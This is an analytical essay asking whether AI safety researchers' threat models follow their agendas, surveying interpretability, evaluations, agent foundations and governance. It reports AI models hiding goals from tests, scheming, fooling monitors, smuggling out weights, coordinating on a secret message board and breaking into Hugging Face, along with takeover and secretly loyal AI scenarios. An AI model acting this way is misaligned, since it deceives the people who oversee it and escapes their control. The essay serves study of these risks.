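# Do AI alignment researchers' threat models follow their research agendas?

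## What are a threat model and a research agenda?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It grew out of the worry that a very capable system with the wrong goals could do humanity permanent harm. Researchers disagree about how that harm would come about. Some expect AI systems to take control from people, some expect a few people to use AI to take control, and others expect the harm to come more gradually. Many of them also work on a method that would prevent the particular disaster they describe.

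Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes both a threat model and a research agenda in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He worries that training could give an AI system the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, without anyone intending either. Watching the system's behaviour is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive system could hide them. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. His remedy is interpretability, research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, and he hopes it will become something like an MRI scan for AI. Anthropic made interpretability a central part of its research when it was founded, and it aims to detect most problems in its models this way by 2027.

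The threat here is that an AI system hides its goals, and the proposed remedy is a tool for looking inside the system. Someone who believes that AI systems can hide their goals has good reason to build such a tool. But someone who has spent years building the tool might also come to see hidden goals as the most important danger, and an outsider could not tell these two people apart. Before weighing these explanations, it helps to define "threat model" and "research agenda" precisely.

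### Threat models

A threat model is an account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety at Google DeepMind, divides it into two parts. The development model covers how people come to build AGI, which Shah uses loosely to mean any powerful AI system. The risk model covers how that AI then causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.

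Shah argues for the division by showing what is missing when a threat model has only one half. Suppose the danger is a "utility maximiser", a machine that picks whatever action best serves a fixed goal. Such a machine would seek power, resources and its own survival, since these help with almost any goal. This risk model suggests remedies, such as building systems that maximise less hard or that learn their goal from human behaviour. But nobody has explained how people would come to build this machine, so nobody can say how likely it is. Suppose instead that AGI will come from larger language models, or from neural networks that learn by trial and error. Shah finds both routes plausible, but neither yet includes an account of what goes wrong, so researchers don't know what to fix.

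His own threat model has both halves. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, perhaps because of a pandemic, and the AI adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Five kinds of remedy follow from this threat model, including interpretability to check that the network learned the right concepts, adversarial training to search for cases where it adapts badly, and a rule that returns the system to a safe default in unfamiliar situations.

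*Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by Shah's colleagues at DeepMind, gives a fuller example, a threat model that the company's safety researchers could broadly agree on. In the development half, companies scale up existing deep learning and refine the results with human feedback, with few fundamental inventions still to come. In the risk half, training sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour, and sometimes instils a goal that looks right in training but turns out wrong elsewhere. The result is a system that plans ahead and seeks power to reach a goal nobody intended. It deceives its overseers so that they don't catch it, and the people in charge fail to understand the warning signs.

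Part of the match between threat models and research is deliberate. In a companion piece, the *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), the DeepMind team judged ten threat models by how well each helps researchers come up with projects and choose among them. One was a well-known report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which broke the argument that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe into six claims and estimated a roughly 5% chance of one by 2070. The reviewers marked it down for lacking a development model, partly because this "makes it hard to come up with concrete research questions". If researchers write threat models to find projects, we would expect the projects to relate to the threats, so a match alone is weak evidence of bias.

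A threat model does not fully determine a research agenda. Shah's single threat model leads to five kinds of work, so a researcher who accepts it still has to choose among them. One kind of work can also serve several threat models. Amodei recommends interpretability both for countering deceptive AI and for blocking the tricks criminals use to get dangerous information out of a model. So a researcher who pairs one danger with one method usually had other logically consistent options.

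### Research agendas

A research agenda is a sustained programme of work with its own methods and questions. It is based on a theory of change, the steps by which the research should reduce a danger. The research group Arb Research covered dozens of agendas in its 2025 review of technical AI safety and wrote out a theory of change for most of them. For tests of how long a task an AI can complete by itself, the theory is roughly that researchers can see from the trend in task length when models are gaining dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or speeding up AI research. Companies and regulators would then know which security measures they already need.

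An agenda's theory of change includes beliefs about danger. The agenda with the most staff in Arb's review, at more than 500 full-time workers, is "iterative alignment", in which developers repeatedly nudge a model towards better outputs. Arb's theory of change for it is mostly a list of assumptions, including that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice and that it will not develop an inner goal-seeking process. Anyone who rejected those assumptions would have little reason to expect the work to prevent a catastrophe. But the people doing the work may not all have considered the assumptions, let alone believe them. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so they may have reconstructed some of the theories of change themselves. A close match between an agenda and a threat model in the review may therefore come from the reviewers rather than the researchers.

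Four families of work come up again and again in these disputes.

- Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's behaviour inside the model. Some want a complete circuit diagram of its computations, while others settle for quick probes that might reveal a hidden goal.
- Evaluations, or evals, are tests of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that bear on its safety. A tester might check whether a model knows enough to help with a biological weapon, or whether it can tell a test from real use.
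- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agents and optimisation are. Its practitioners hope to prove what any safe and highly capable system must be like, and eventually to design one on that basis.
- AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Allan Dafoe (2018), in *Governing the AI Revolution*, listed mass unemployment, reinforced authoritarianism and strategic instability among the problems it faces.

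Arb's review leaves governance out altogether, so any comparison between governance and the technical families has to draw on other material.

### The main scenarios

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) gives short definitions of five scenarios, written for a survey of safety and governance researchers. These scenarios are a convenient starting list, although the list now needs a sixth.

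In the oldest scenario, a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world, and little of what people value survives. Readers associate this scenario with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the survey used the title as its label. Clarke and colleagues later regretted that choice because Bostrom also describes many other scenarios.

Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), called that the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe and offered two alternatives. In one, many AI systems seek influence. Training tries out enormous numbers of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well, because while humans are in charge, pleasing them is a good way to get influence. Selecting the systems that seem nice doesn't help, since an influence-seeker's best strategy is then to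 seem nice. Such systems stay useful and apparently harmless until society depends on them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures, and people cannot get control back.

In Christiano's other story, people gradually lose control because AI makes it far easier to pursue goals that can be measured, and these are seldom quite what people want. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime, or by hiding information and suppressing complaints. Companies can raise profits by serving customers or by manipulating them. For a while people notice when the measures fail and patch them. Eventually the systems grow too complicated for people to reason about and correct, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano left it somewhat unclear whether the AI systems in this story seek power. DeepMind's reviewers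 analysed a version in which they don't, partly because many readers remember the story that way.

Both the sudden takeover and the influence-seeking story are cases of misaligned AI takeover, a catastrophe in which AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended take control from people. The gradual story has much the same outcome, though perhaps without any system trying to bring it about.

In the remaining scenarios, people do the harm on purpose. The survey defines war as a conflict between humans that becomes an existential catastrophe and would not have done so without developments in AI. Misuse covers other deliberate uses of AI that end in existential catastrophe.

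The sixth scenario is AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power. Tom Davidson points out in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that check. The loyalty might also be secret. The head of a company could have AI systems build it into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on, until armies relied on AI that was secretly loyal to that person. A respondent to the 2020 survey who feared this would have had to choose misuse or "other scenarios".

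These categories overlap. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, arguing that the two call for much the same work. For instance, searching for an AI that is waiting to betray its makers is technically close to searching for one with a hidden trigger that somebody planted. Davidson makes a similar point about coups, noting that audits that look for unintended goals can also look for secret loyalties. If they are right, a researcher could start worrying about a different scenario while doing the same work, and a comparison of job titles with feared scenarios would miss the change.

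### What can match what

A researcher's agenda might correspond to their opinion about which scenario is most likely, how likely an AI catastrophe of any kind is, or which research is most useful. These are separate opinions, but people who say that researchers "believe in" their threat models tend not to distinguish them.

The first two can differ. The chance of a misaligned AI takeover is the chance of any AI catastrophe multiplied by the share of that chance that takeover accounts for. Suppose one researcher, Ana, puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and gives takeover 70% of it, so her chance of takeover is 1.4%. Another, Ben, puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, thinks war is the most likely form, and gives takeover 25%, so his chance of takeover is 10%. Takeover is Ana's leading scenario and not Ben's, but Ben thinks it is about seven times as likely as she does. Clarke and colleagues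 asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe had happened and then say how likely it was that each scenario had caused it. The DeepMind team framed its shared threat model the same way. Answers to that question don't show how likely a researcher thinks a catastrophe is. Clarke and colleagues also deliberately did not ask which interventions would help.

Researchers can work on a threat they think is unlikely, as Shah does. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said that catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen. He doubts that companies will ever train AI systems by trial and error on tasks lasting a year, and puts the limit at perhaps a week or a month. He argued that training on tasks of that length should at worst teach a system to cheat for a good score at the end of the task, which is a long way from plotting to take over the world.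 But he finds the worse outcome plausible enough to justify a large effort, and gives this as his reason for working on it. Asked about ways to hold companies to account, he said that if he had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be producing public safety scorecards for AI companies, which is much closer to governance than to his present job.

People who agree on how likely each outcome is can still disagree about what to work on, because the usefulness of the work also depends on how bad the outcome would be, how much the work could change it, and how many people are already working on it. Davidson thinks AI-enabled coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected, and that they would be worth working on even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad. One reader objected that if a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value but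 prevent an AI takeover that would destroy nearly all of it, anyone who thinks AI takeover is more than 10% likely might prefer not to work against the coup. Davidson answered that measures against coups don't typically make AI takeover more likely, and that each measure needs to be checked separately.

A researcher can also keep a threat model while losing some confidence in the agenda meant to address it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) partly in answer to Amodei's essay, and says he used to hold the position he criticises there. He still wants to detect deceptive AI, but no longer expects interpretability to do so with high reliability.

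Amodei's scenario and his preferred research go together, but he fits the pattern less neatly than that suggests, because his essay gives no probability for a catastrophe. He notes that some people find the theoretical arguments that training will produce deceitful, power-seeking systems thoroughly compelling, while others find them "laughably unconvincing", and he says he can sympathise with both.

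## What dangers do interpretability and evaluation researchers describe?

Interpretability researchers mostly describe an AI system that behaves well while hiding its goals. Evaluation researchers describe a wider range of dangers, from criminals using a capable chatbot to AI systems that secretly corrupt their successors. Most of the dangers they describe would give some measurable sign before the worst happened.

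### Interpretability and the hidden goal

Amodei never tells his scenario as a single story, but its steps are easy to put in order.

1. Developers grow an AI system more than they build it. They choose the data and the training method, but can't predict in detail what the training will produce.
2. Training happens to give the system "an ability to deceive humans and an inclination to seek power".
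3. The developers test the system by interacting with it. It behaves well, because it is deceiving them.
4. They deploy it. In April 2025 Amodei thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that they would be central to the economy and national security.

Interpretability would interrupt this sequence at the third step by finding the problem that the developers' other tests missed. Amodei says little about what the system would do once deployed, so in Shah's terms he has a fairly full development model but only the beginning of a risk model.

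The argument depends heavily on the goal being hidden. If ordinary tests revealed that a system was power-seeking, developers could catch it by testing more, and interpretability would be one useful tool among several. But if the system can pass any behavioural test, more of them won't help, and looking inside starts to seem necessary. A clean result could mean that the AI is safe or that it is good at hiding that it isn't. *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who passed drug tests for years while doping.

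Amodei wants interpretability to work like a "test set" for alignment. In machine learning, a test set is data that developers keep out of training, since a model can do well on familiar data by memorising it. Human feedback and similar methods shape how a model behaves, and may only train it to look aligned. A scan of its internals gives an independent check, but only while developers keep the scan out of training. He therefore warns them against rewarding a model for innocent-looking internals, and against consulting the scan too often during one training run, because each correction leaks a little information about the check into training.

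Someone who accepted all of Amodei's scenario, including the hidden goal, could reasonably work on AI control or chain-of-thought monitoring instead of interpretability. According to Arb Research, AI control researchers assume that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures. They look for procedures that would get useful work out of such systems anyway. Other researchers monitor the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which they can read without understanding the model's internals.

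A hidden goal also makes a lack of evidence harder to interpret. When Amodei wrote his essay, he thought nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. He thought any "smoking gun" would most likely come from interpretability, and gave that as another reason to invest in it. This reasoning is coherent, but it means that a lack of evidence does little to weaken the case for the method. The closest thing to a test in his essay is an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, which is encouraging, although the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

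Many of the interpretability agendas in Arb's review are concerned with a model that behaves safely but may not be safe. Some researchers look for signs of deception inside a model that would show up "even if its overt behavior is perfectly safe". Some try to extract information that a model has but leaves out of its answers, for example that somebody is testing it. Others compare a model before and after safety training to see whether the training changed its internal workings or only its outward behavior.

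Other interpretability work is useful even if models have no hidden goals. Researchers can trace harmful behaviour they have already seen back to particular training examples. People who adjust a model's internal activity while it runs may only want to "slightly encourage the model to be nice". Amodei also lists mundane uses, such as explaining mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to do. These are good reasons to do interpretability even without a fear of deceptive AI, but that fear makes the work seem urgent.

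### Evaluations and early warnings

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, fears that humanity "could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than us". It describes a disaster that most people don't want, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. Either decision-makers don't see the danger coming, or some of them see it but fail to coordinate. METR wants to supply "evidence-backed early warnings", which would help decision-makers who haven't seen the danger more than those who have but can't agree on what to do. But METR also wants to help outsiders verify what developers are doing about the risk.

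In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied "rogue deployments", in which a group of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It chose them as a smaller event that would come before a catastrophe and give early warning of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the evidence included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against the companies' defences. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

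METR can measure the danger of rogue deployments in advance if small ones become possible well before large ones. The warning also has to reach the public, but METR let each company leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. A company that disliked the findings could therefore have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing.

Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation founded in London in 2023, worries about scheming, which it defines as "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals". Its *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) gives an unusually detailed scenario.

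1. An AI company automates its own research. Its AI systems do more work than people can supervise, and progress no longer depends on any human understanding it.
2. Training on long tasks has rewarded these systems for acquiring resources, and for misbehaviour that their overseers didn't notice.
3. The systems pass their evaluations and follow instructions when someone is watching.
4. They make research decisions that leave later systems harder to oversee, and pass their own goals on to them. "No single decision would be obviously wrong. The cumulative effect could be catastrophic."
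5. One of the successors is a superintelligence with those goals.

Apollo wants to catch scheming before the third step, while the systems are still bad at concealing it. Its scenario is close to Amodei's. When Apollo launched, it planned to work on deception with both interpretability and behavioural tests, so it belonged to both families of research with a single threat model.

In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research says that a scheming model can escape detection by testers only if two conditions hold. The model must be good at choosing when to misbehave, and people must understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

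In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, reported that measured awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2% in one Claude model to 20.6% in experimental models. When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased, so a good test result may partly reflect a model's knowledge that it is being tested. The evidence on monitoring was more encouraging. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described experiments in which models tried to solve one scientific problem while convincing a monitor that they were working on another. Monitors that could read the models' reasoning usually caught them, largely because the models nearly always wrote down their plan for evading the monitor. But METR also found that a small model trained directly against a much larger monitor could learn to fool it.

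Apollo has responded by changing its methods. In May 2026 it made research on how training produces scheming its first priority and evaluations its second, because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Two months later it proposed that outsiders inspect models partway through training, when scheming might still be visible. That summer, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Apollo argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's threat model stayed much the same as its methods changed, but each new method was also work that Apollo could do itself.

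The UK government's AI Security Institute starts from a different set of dangers. Its *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk, including cyberattacks, the misuse of science, other crime, and the use of AI to manipulate people. In the crime scenario, someone who wants to break the law but lacks the skill gets it from a model. The Institute's researchers can test for this fairly directly by giving a model a large set of requests, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing, and having another model grade how much the answers would help. Developers can then train the model to refuse. This danger doesn't depend on the model hiding its abilities, since the criminal wants to use all of them. The Institute still finds that automated tests of hacking ability can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model, so it also has human experts probe the models.

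One of the six areas, autonomous systems, is closer to METR's and Apollo's concerns. The danger there is that "models may increasingly be able to autonomously cause catastrophic harms". The Institute's researchers break a feared ability into smaller ones and test each. They wrote 50 tasks to test the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the AI tries to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while doing a legitimate job under monitoring. Some of the smaller abilities should appear before the full one, so testers can report progress toward it.

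The Institute's list partly reflects its position in government, since the Institute favours risks to national security and solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver. The evaluators' scenarios differ, but in all of them an ability or a tendency shows up in a test before it causes a catastrophe.

Evaluation and interpretability agendas also seem to be aimed at about equally difficult versions of the alignment problem. Arb's reviewers guessed how difficult a version each agenda was aimed at. In the hardest version, power-seeking is widespread and models can deceive people without practice. The reviewers put eight of the twelve rated interpretability agendas and seven of the eleven rated evaluation agendas in the two hardest categories. These ratings are guesses about agendas, so they don't measure how pessimistic the researchers are.

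### A tester who fears chaos

Hobbhahn leads an organisation that tests for scheming, but scheming is not central to the catastrophe he described in early 2025. His personal post *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) gives his median scenario for a catastrophe, which he distinguishes from his median scenario for AI as a whole. He had previously expected something like Christiano's *What failure looks like*, with scheming playing a bigger part early on, but had come to expect a messier story.

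In the new story, companies learn to align AI well enough for it to be a major strategic advantage, but not well enough to control a superintelligence reliably. Getting from one to the other takes between six months and three years. That is slow enough for people to keep a lot of influence, and fast enough to put them under great pressure. The companies race each other, the US and China do the same, and no institution has a workable plan. Everyone's behaviour is plausible given their incentives. Then one of five things goes wrong:

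- a war breaks out over AI, or in anticipation of it;
- a country or a malicious group uses AI to do large-scale harm, perhaps with a new pandemic;
- a company becomes too powerful for any government to control and grabs power;
- a country does the same to the rest of the world;
- a misaligned AI takes over.

Hobbhahn can't say which is most likely to come first.

AI agents routinely scheme in this world. People regularly catch them trying to switch off their guardrails or deceive their users, and keep using them because "they are also really good at coding". This challenges the theory of change behind evaluations, because the tests work and everyone knows the results, but no company or government takes drastic action. In METR's terms, people have seen the danger and failed to coordinate. Better tests might reduce the confusion somewhat, but they wouldn't remove the reasons to race.

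Hobbhahn wrote that the situation "makes it really unclear what to work on", and he would have preferred a single component to work on. Someone fitting a threat model to an evaluation organisation's programme would be very unlikely to arrive at this one. It is a counterexample to the idea that researchers describe only dangers they can address, though a limited one, because misaligned AI is among his five endings and tests for scheming are relevant to it.

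A commenter on *Catastrophe through Chaos* fits the usual pattern better. The commenter, who had nearly founded an emergency response team three years earlier, argued that such a world needs teams of that kind. The commenter complained that funders had declined to pay for the team while putting tens of millions into evaluations.

In September 2026 Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI. According to Apollo's summary, he said the tools for detecting it were getting worse and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. He may still have believed in the chaos scenario, since the head of a testing organisation would naturally talk to senators about testing. But anyone who knew only the testimony and Apollo's official publications would think his fears matched his work more closely than they did in early 2025.

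### Testing present models for future dangers

Researchers use existing models to study scheming and takeover, which are dangers from very capable AI. Critics argue that these models lack what the scenarios require. A schemer needs goals that stay the same across situations and a long-term plan it can carry out, but language models can change their answer when someone slightly rewords the question.

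The critics offer a simpler explanation for the alarming results. A model given a scene with conflicting instructions will choose one and reason its way to an action that follows from it. If the scene involves an AI that is about to be replaced, the action may look like self-preservation. In other settings the same model will write about the oneness of the universe, and nobody infers from this that future AI will be religious. On this view, such experiments show that models can reason and that their training is fragile. The critics therefore consider the word "misaligned" misleading, because it suggests a system with its own aims when developers have only failed to make a product behave. Arb Research records similar objections to research on deception, including that the scenarios are "artificial and contrived" and that researchers see too many human traits in models.

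A related criticism is that testing and monitoring help companies make today's products safe enough to sell, so companies have reason to pay for them whether or not anyone fears extinction. Safer products may also spread faster and bring in money for the next, more capable generation, much as safety research on self-driving cars would put more of them on the road. Apollo gives this criticism some support, since it now sells companies a monitoring tool for coding agents, called Watcher, and describes its concerns as ranging from leaked passwords and other secrets to scheming. METR fits the criticism less well because it takes no funding from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models.

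Researchers reply that present models are the only ones available to test. Apollo adds that the results might carry over to future models. If the pressure to scheme comes from rewarding models for success on long tasks, rather than from anything specific to one model, researchers can measure that pressure now and extrapolate. Apollo calls this a bet. It also thinks the time to study scheming is limited, a point Hobbhahn made in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Models can now game their oversight without being prompted to, and people can still partly follow their reasoning, but these may not both stay true for long.

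Events in 2026 weakened one part of the criticism by showing that present models can coordinate. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But the agents were trying to do well on a test, which is very different from keeping a hidden goal for months and seeking power to achieve it, so the critics' doubts about lasting goals are still reasonable. If the critics are right, fear of superintelligence may better explain why a researcher took the job than what the job accomplishes.

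### Agendas as evidence

People write research agendas to justify research, so the danger in an agenda will nearly always fit the method. Often they also want money or staff. The AI Security Institute says it published its agenda partly "to motivate support and funding across this research field". METR used its 2025 progress report to tell donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Amodei invites neuroscientists to apply for jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. The authors may be sincere, but anyone with several fears has good reason to lead with the one that the research addresses, as the contrast between Hobbhahn's post and his testimony suggests.

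The best-known agendas are also a poor sample of what researchers think. They tend to come from founders and leaders, and they are still read after people change their minds, as some interpretability researchers have. Arb's reviewers admit that their review mostly covers work on problems that people can already write papers about. They call iterative alignment "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", and it has no manifesto like Amodei's that describes what the people working on it fear.

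A reader usually can't tell from an agenda whether the researchers' fear or their method came first. When Apollo launched in 2023, for example, it said in a single sentence that deception was a crucial step in many catastrophes and that detecting it was the most important and tractable thing to do.

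## What dangers do agent-foundations and governance researchers describe?

Agent-foundations researchers mostly describe a very capable AI that pursues a goal slightly different from the intended one, with disastrous results that tests on weaker systems didn't reveal. Governance researchers describe countries and companies racing to build AI, great powers going to war, and small groups using AI to seize control. Some well-known work doesn't fit this division, including a political campaign that an institute known for its mathematics has run against takeover by misaligned AI.

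### Why agent-foundations researchers want theory

The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote *Why Agent Foundations?* in 2022 to explain to newcomers why researchers study questions like what it means for part of the world to optimise. He starts with what he calls the obvious stupid idea for aligning an AI, which is to have people label outcomes as good or bad and train the AI to produce the good ones.

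People sometimes label bad outcomes as good when training an AI, so the AI learns to produce whatever looks good to them. Even if the labels are perfect, the AI may learn a goal that matches the labels only in training. Wentworth compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but produced humans who use condoms.

Things that look good usually are good, so neither problem seems serious until a powerful system searches hard for ways to score well. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number it made, and heavy lumps when they rewarded it for weight. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. A powerful AI optimising for what looks good might build a world that looks splendid but has no living people in it.

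For this reason, good results from weak systems don't reassure Wentworth much. If developers trained a weak system and a strong one on the same labels, perhaps only the strong one would find outcomes that people label as good but would hate to live with.

His remedy is to look for "True Names", mathematical definitions that stay accurate however hard a system optimises for them. In his example, engineers make sure that the radio signals leaking from a device have zero correlation with the signals inside it, but an attacker still extracts information from the leak with more sophisticated statistics.

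A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak Y equals X². The covariance of X and Y is E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0, so they are uncorrelated. But an attacker who sees Y = 0 knows X exactly. Mutual information captures what correlation misses:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

It is zero only when X and Y are independent, and here it is about 0.92 bits. If engineers reduce it to zero, no statistical method can recover anything about X from that leak.

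Wentworth hopes for equally good definitions of concepts such as goals, optimisers and human values. With a definition of a goal, researchers could check whether a trained system has goals its developers never intended. Interpretability researchers want to do much the same thing, so the two groups partly worry about the same danger, but they disagree about whether researchers need a theory before they can build the tool for checking.

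The radio example shows that some concepts have robust definitions, but not that human values do. Wentworth adds "insofar as such a thing exists" when he mentions human values. A definition also covers only what the engineers thought to include, so an attacker who can't use the radio leak might measure the device's power consumption instead.

Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without theory. Competition and reputation produced decent nails long before economists modeled either mathematically. But people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results, and learned from the failures. With AI, he expects the failures to look fine at first, and people may not get a second try. Much of the case for theory depends on this point. If AI improves gradually and its failures are visible and survivable, theory would still be useful but harder to call necessary.

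### What the theory is missing

Vanessa Kosoy's more technical programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She argues that without such a theory, researchers can't be confident that experimental results will carry over to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms. She wants to be able to prove that a design is aligned, given some assumptions, much as cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure. Researchers would still have to check the assumptions, which can fail in practice, as when someone uses their birthday as the password for a provably secure protocol.

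Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI begins with no knowledge of its environment, updates its beliefs based on what it observes, gives more weight to simpler explanations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Kosoy uses its shortcomings as a list of what a theory of agents still has to explain.

One danger is the problem of traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo. For example, an agent might face two doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent failure, with no way to tell which is which. Whichever door it tends to choose, that choice is wrong in some possible world, and the agent can't learn from the mistake. So no learning method can guarantee good results in every such world. Standard guarantees in learning theory often avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake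 can be undone.

AIXI's reward also depends only on its own observations, while people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. An agent rewarded for reports that malaria was gone could get as much reward by falsifying the reports as by curing people. This is a version of Wentworth's splendid facade.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a related gap between traditional models of rational action and real AI systems. The traditional models treat an agent as separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to change, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world. It also has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts may work against each other.

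These problems can seem remote from any catastrophe, and Kosoy says people often ask her why a particular one matters. She answers that if researchers don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity. An AI that has it would work in a way nobody understands, and would probably be misaligned because alignment is a small target.

This argument would make every basic question about agency relevant to safety, but it assumes that safety has to come from an AI strong enough to protect people from other AIs. Someone who expected a treaty or many weaker systems to provide that protection would not be troubled by the first half of the dilemma. The second half assumes that people rarely succeed in aligning something they don't fully understand. Kosoy says she studies agents because both the dangers she wants to address and the solution she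 has in mind involve them, so the match between her threat model and her agenda is deliberate.

Other researchers also distrust tests on weak systems, but don't conclude that theory has to come first. The *Threat Model Literature Review* describes a scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which a model learns how its trainers think and behaves well as long as they are in control. The reviewers conclude from it that progress on fixing current systems may make developers overconfident. But the remedies Cotra considers include using interpretability to select for good motives, and supervising how a model reaches a result instead of the result itself. In *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly worries that a model could do well in training "yet act unsafely in a different setting". The Institute supports theoretical work alongside extensive testing.

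The fear that success on weak systems will mislead people therefore doesn't explain why someone works on agent foundations unless that person also doubts that better experiments will solve the problem. Kosoy thinks that theory and experiment together can be extremely powerful. She is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution, but much less sure that the solution will arrive in time.

### Races, wars and coups

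Governance researchers look for the danger mainly in how people and institutions behave. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, describes four sources of catastrophe:

- Rulers could use lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship very hard to remove.
- AI could tempt a great power to attack before a rival grows stronger, or could speed up a crisis until humans can't manage it.
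- Developers could build superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values.
- Competition could repeatedly force people to give up what they value in order to keep their wealth and power.

Misuse by criminals and terrorists gets less space. Dafoe treats it mainly as a near-term security problem, though he expects solving such problems to help with later ones.

Racing makes several of these dangers worse. Suppose a company needs six months to check a new system. The company bears the cost of the delay and may lose its lead, while the whole world benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. Two companies might both prefer that both wait, yet still rush because neither trusts the other to wait. Dafoe suggests that a race may be more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but he presents this as a question for research.

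The measures he considers would interrupt a race at different points. Under informal norms, actors would know which behaviour their rivals would punish. An international agency could set safety standards, so that everyone knew what a promise to be careful required. With inspection powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, it could also identify who broke that promise and authorise sanctions. A stronger body could enforce the rules itself. The most ambitious version would remove all competitors by giving an international authority a monopoly on the dangerous technology.

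Dafoe lists six conditions that make such cooperation more likely, and in 2018 he thought AI looked worse than other domains on four of them. Compliance is hard to define and verify, undetected cheating could do great damage, and the temptation to cheat is strong. He was more hopeful that countries might come to see an unrestricted race as a threat to everyone's existence, which would give them a strong shared interest in an agreement.

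*AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, covers concentration of power in more detail. Besides openly or secretly loyal AI workforces, it describes a third route to power, in which a few people have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Davidson thinks someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI.

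The proposed safeguards again apply at different steps. Rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup would deprive a leader of an obedient workforce. Independent audits would look for secret loyalties before an army depends on the systems. Armed forces could also buy AI from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalty would not spread through all their systems. Giving several institutions access to the most capable systems would prevent one group from having sole access. Several of these measures need technical work, since a law against secret loyalties does little if nobody can detect them.

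Measures against one governance danger can make another worse. An international monopoly on advanced AI would end the race, but it would also put the means of a coup in one place. Davidson and colleagues are wary of centralised AI projects for this reason, and Dafoe asks how people could build such a monopoly without it sliding into totalitarianism. So two governance researchers who agree about how AI works could still want opposite institutions, depending on whether they worry more about races or coups.

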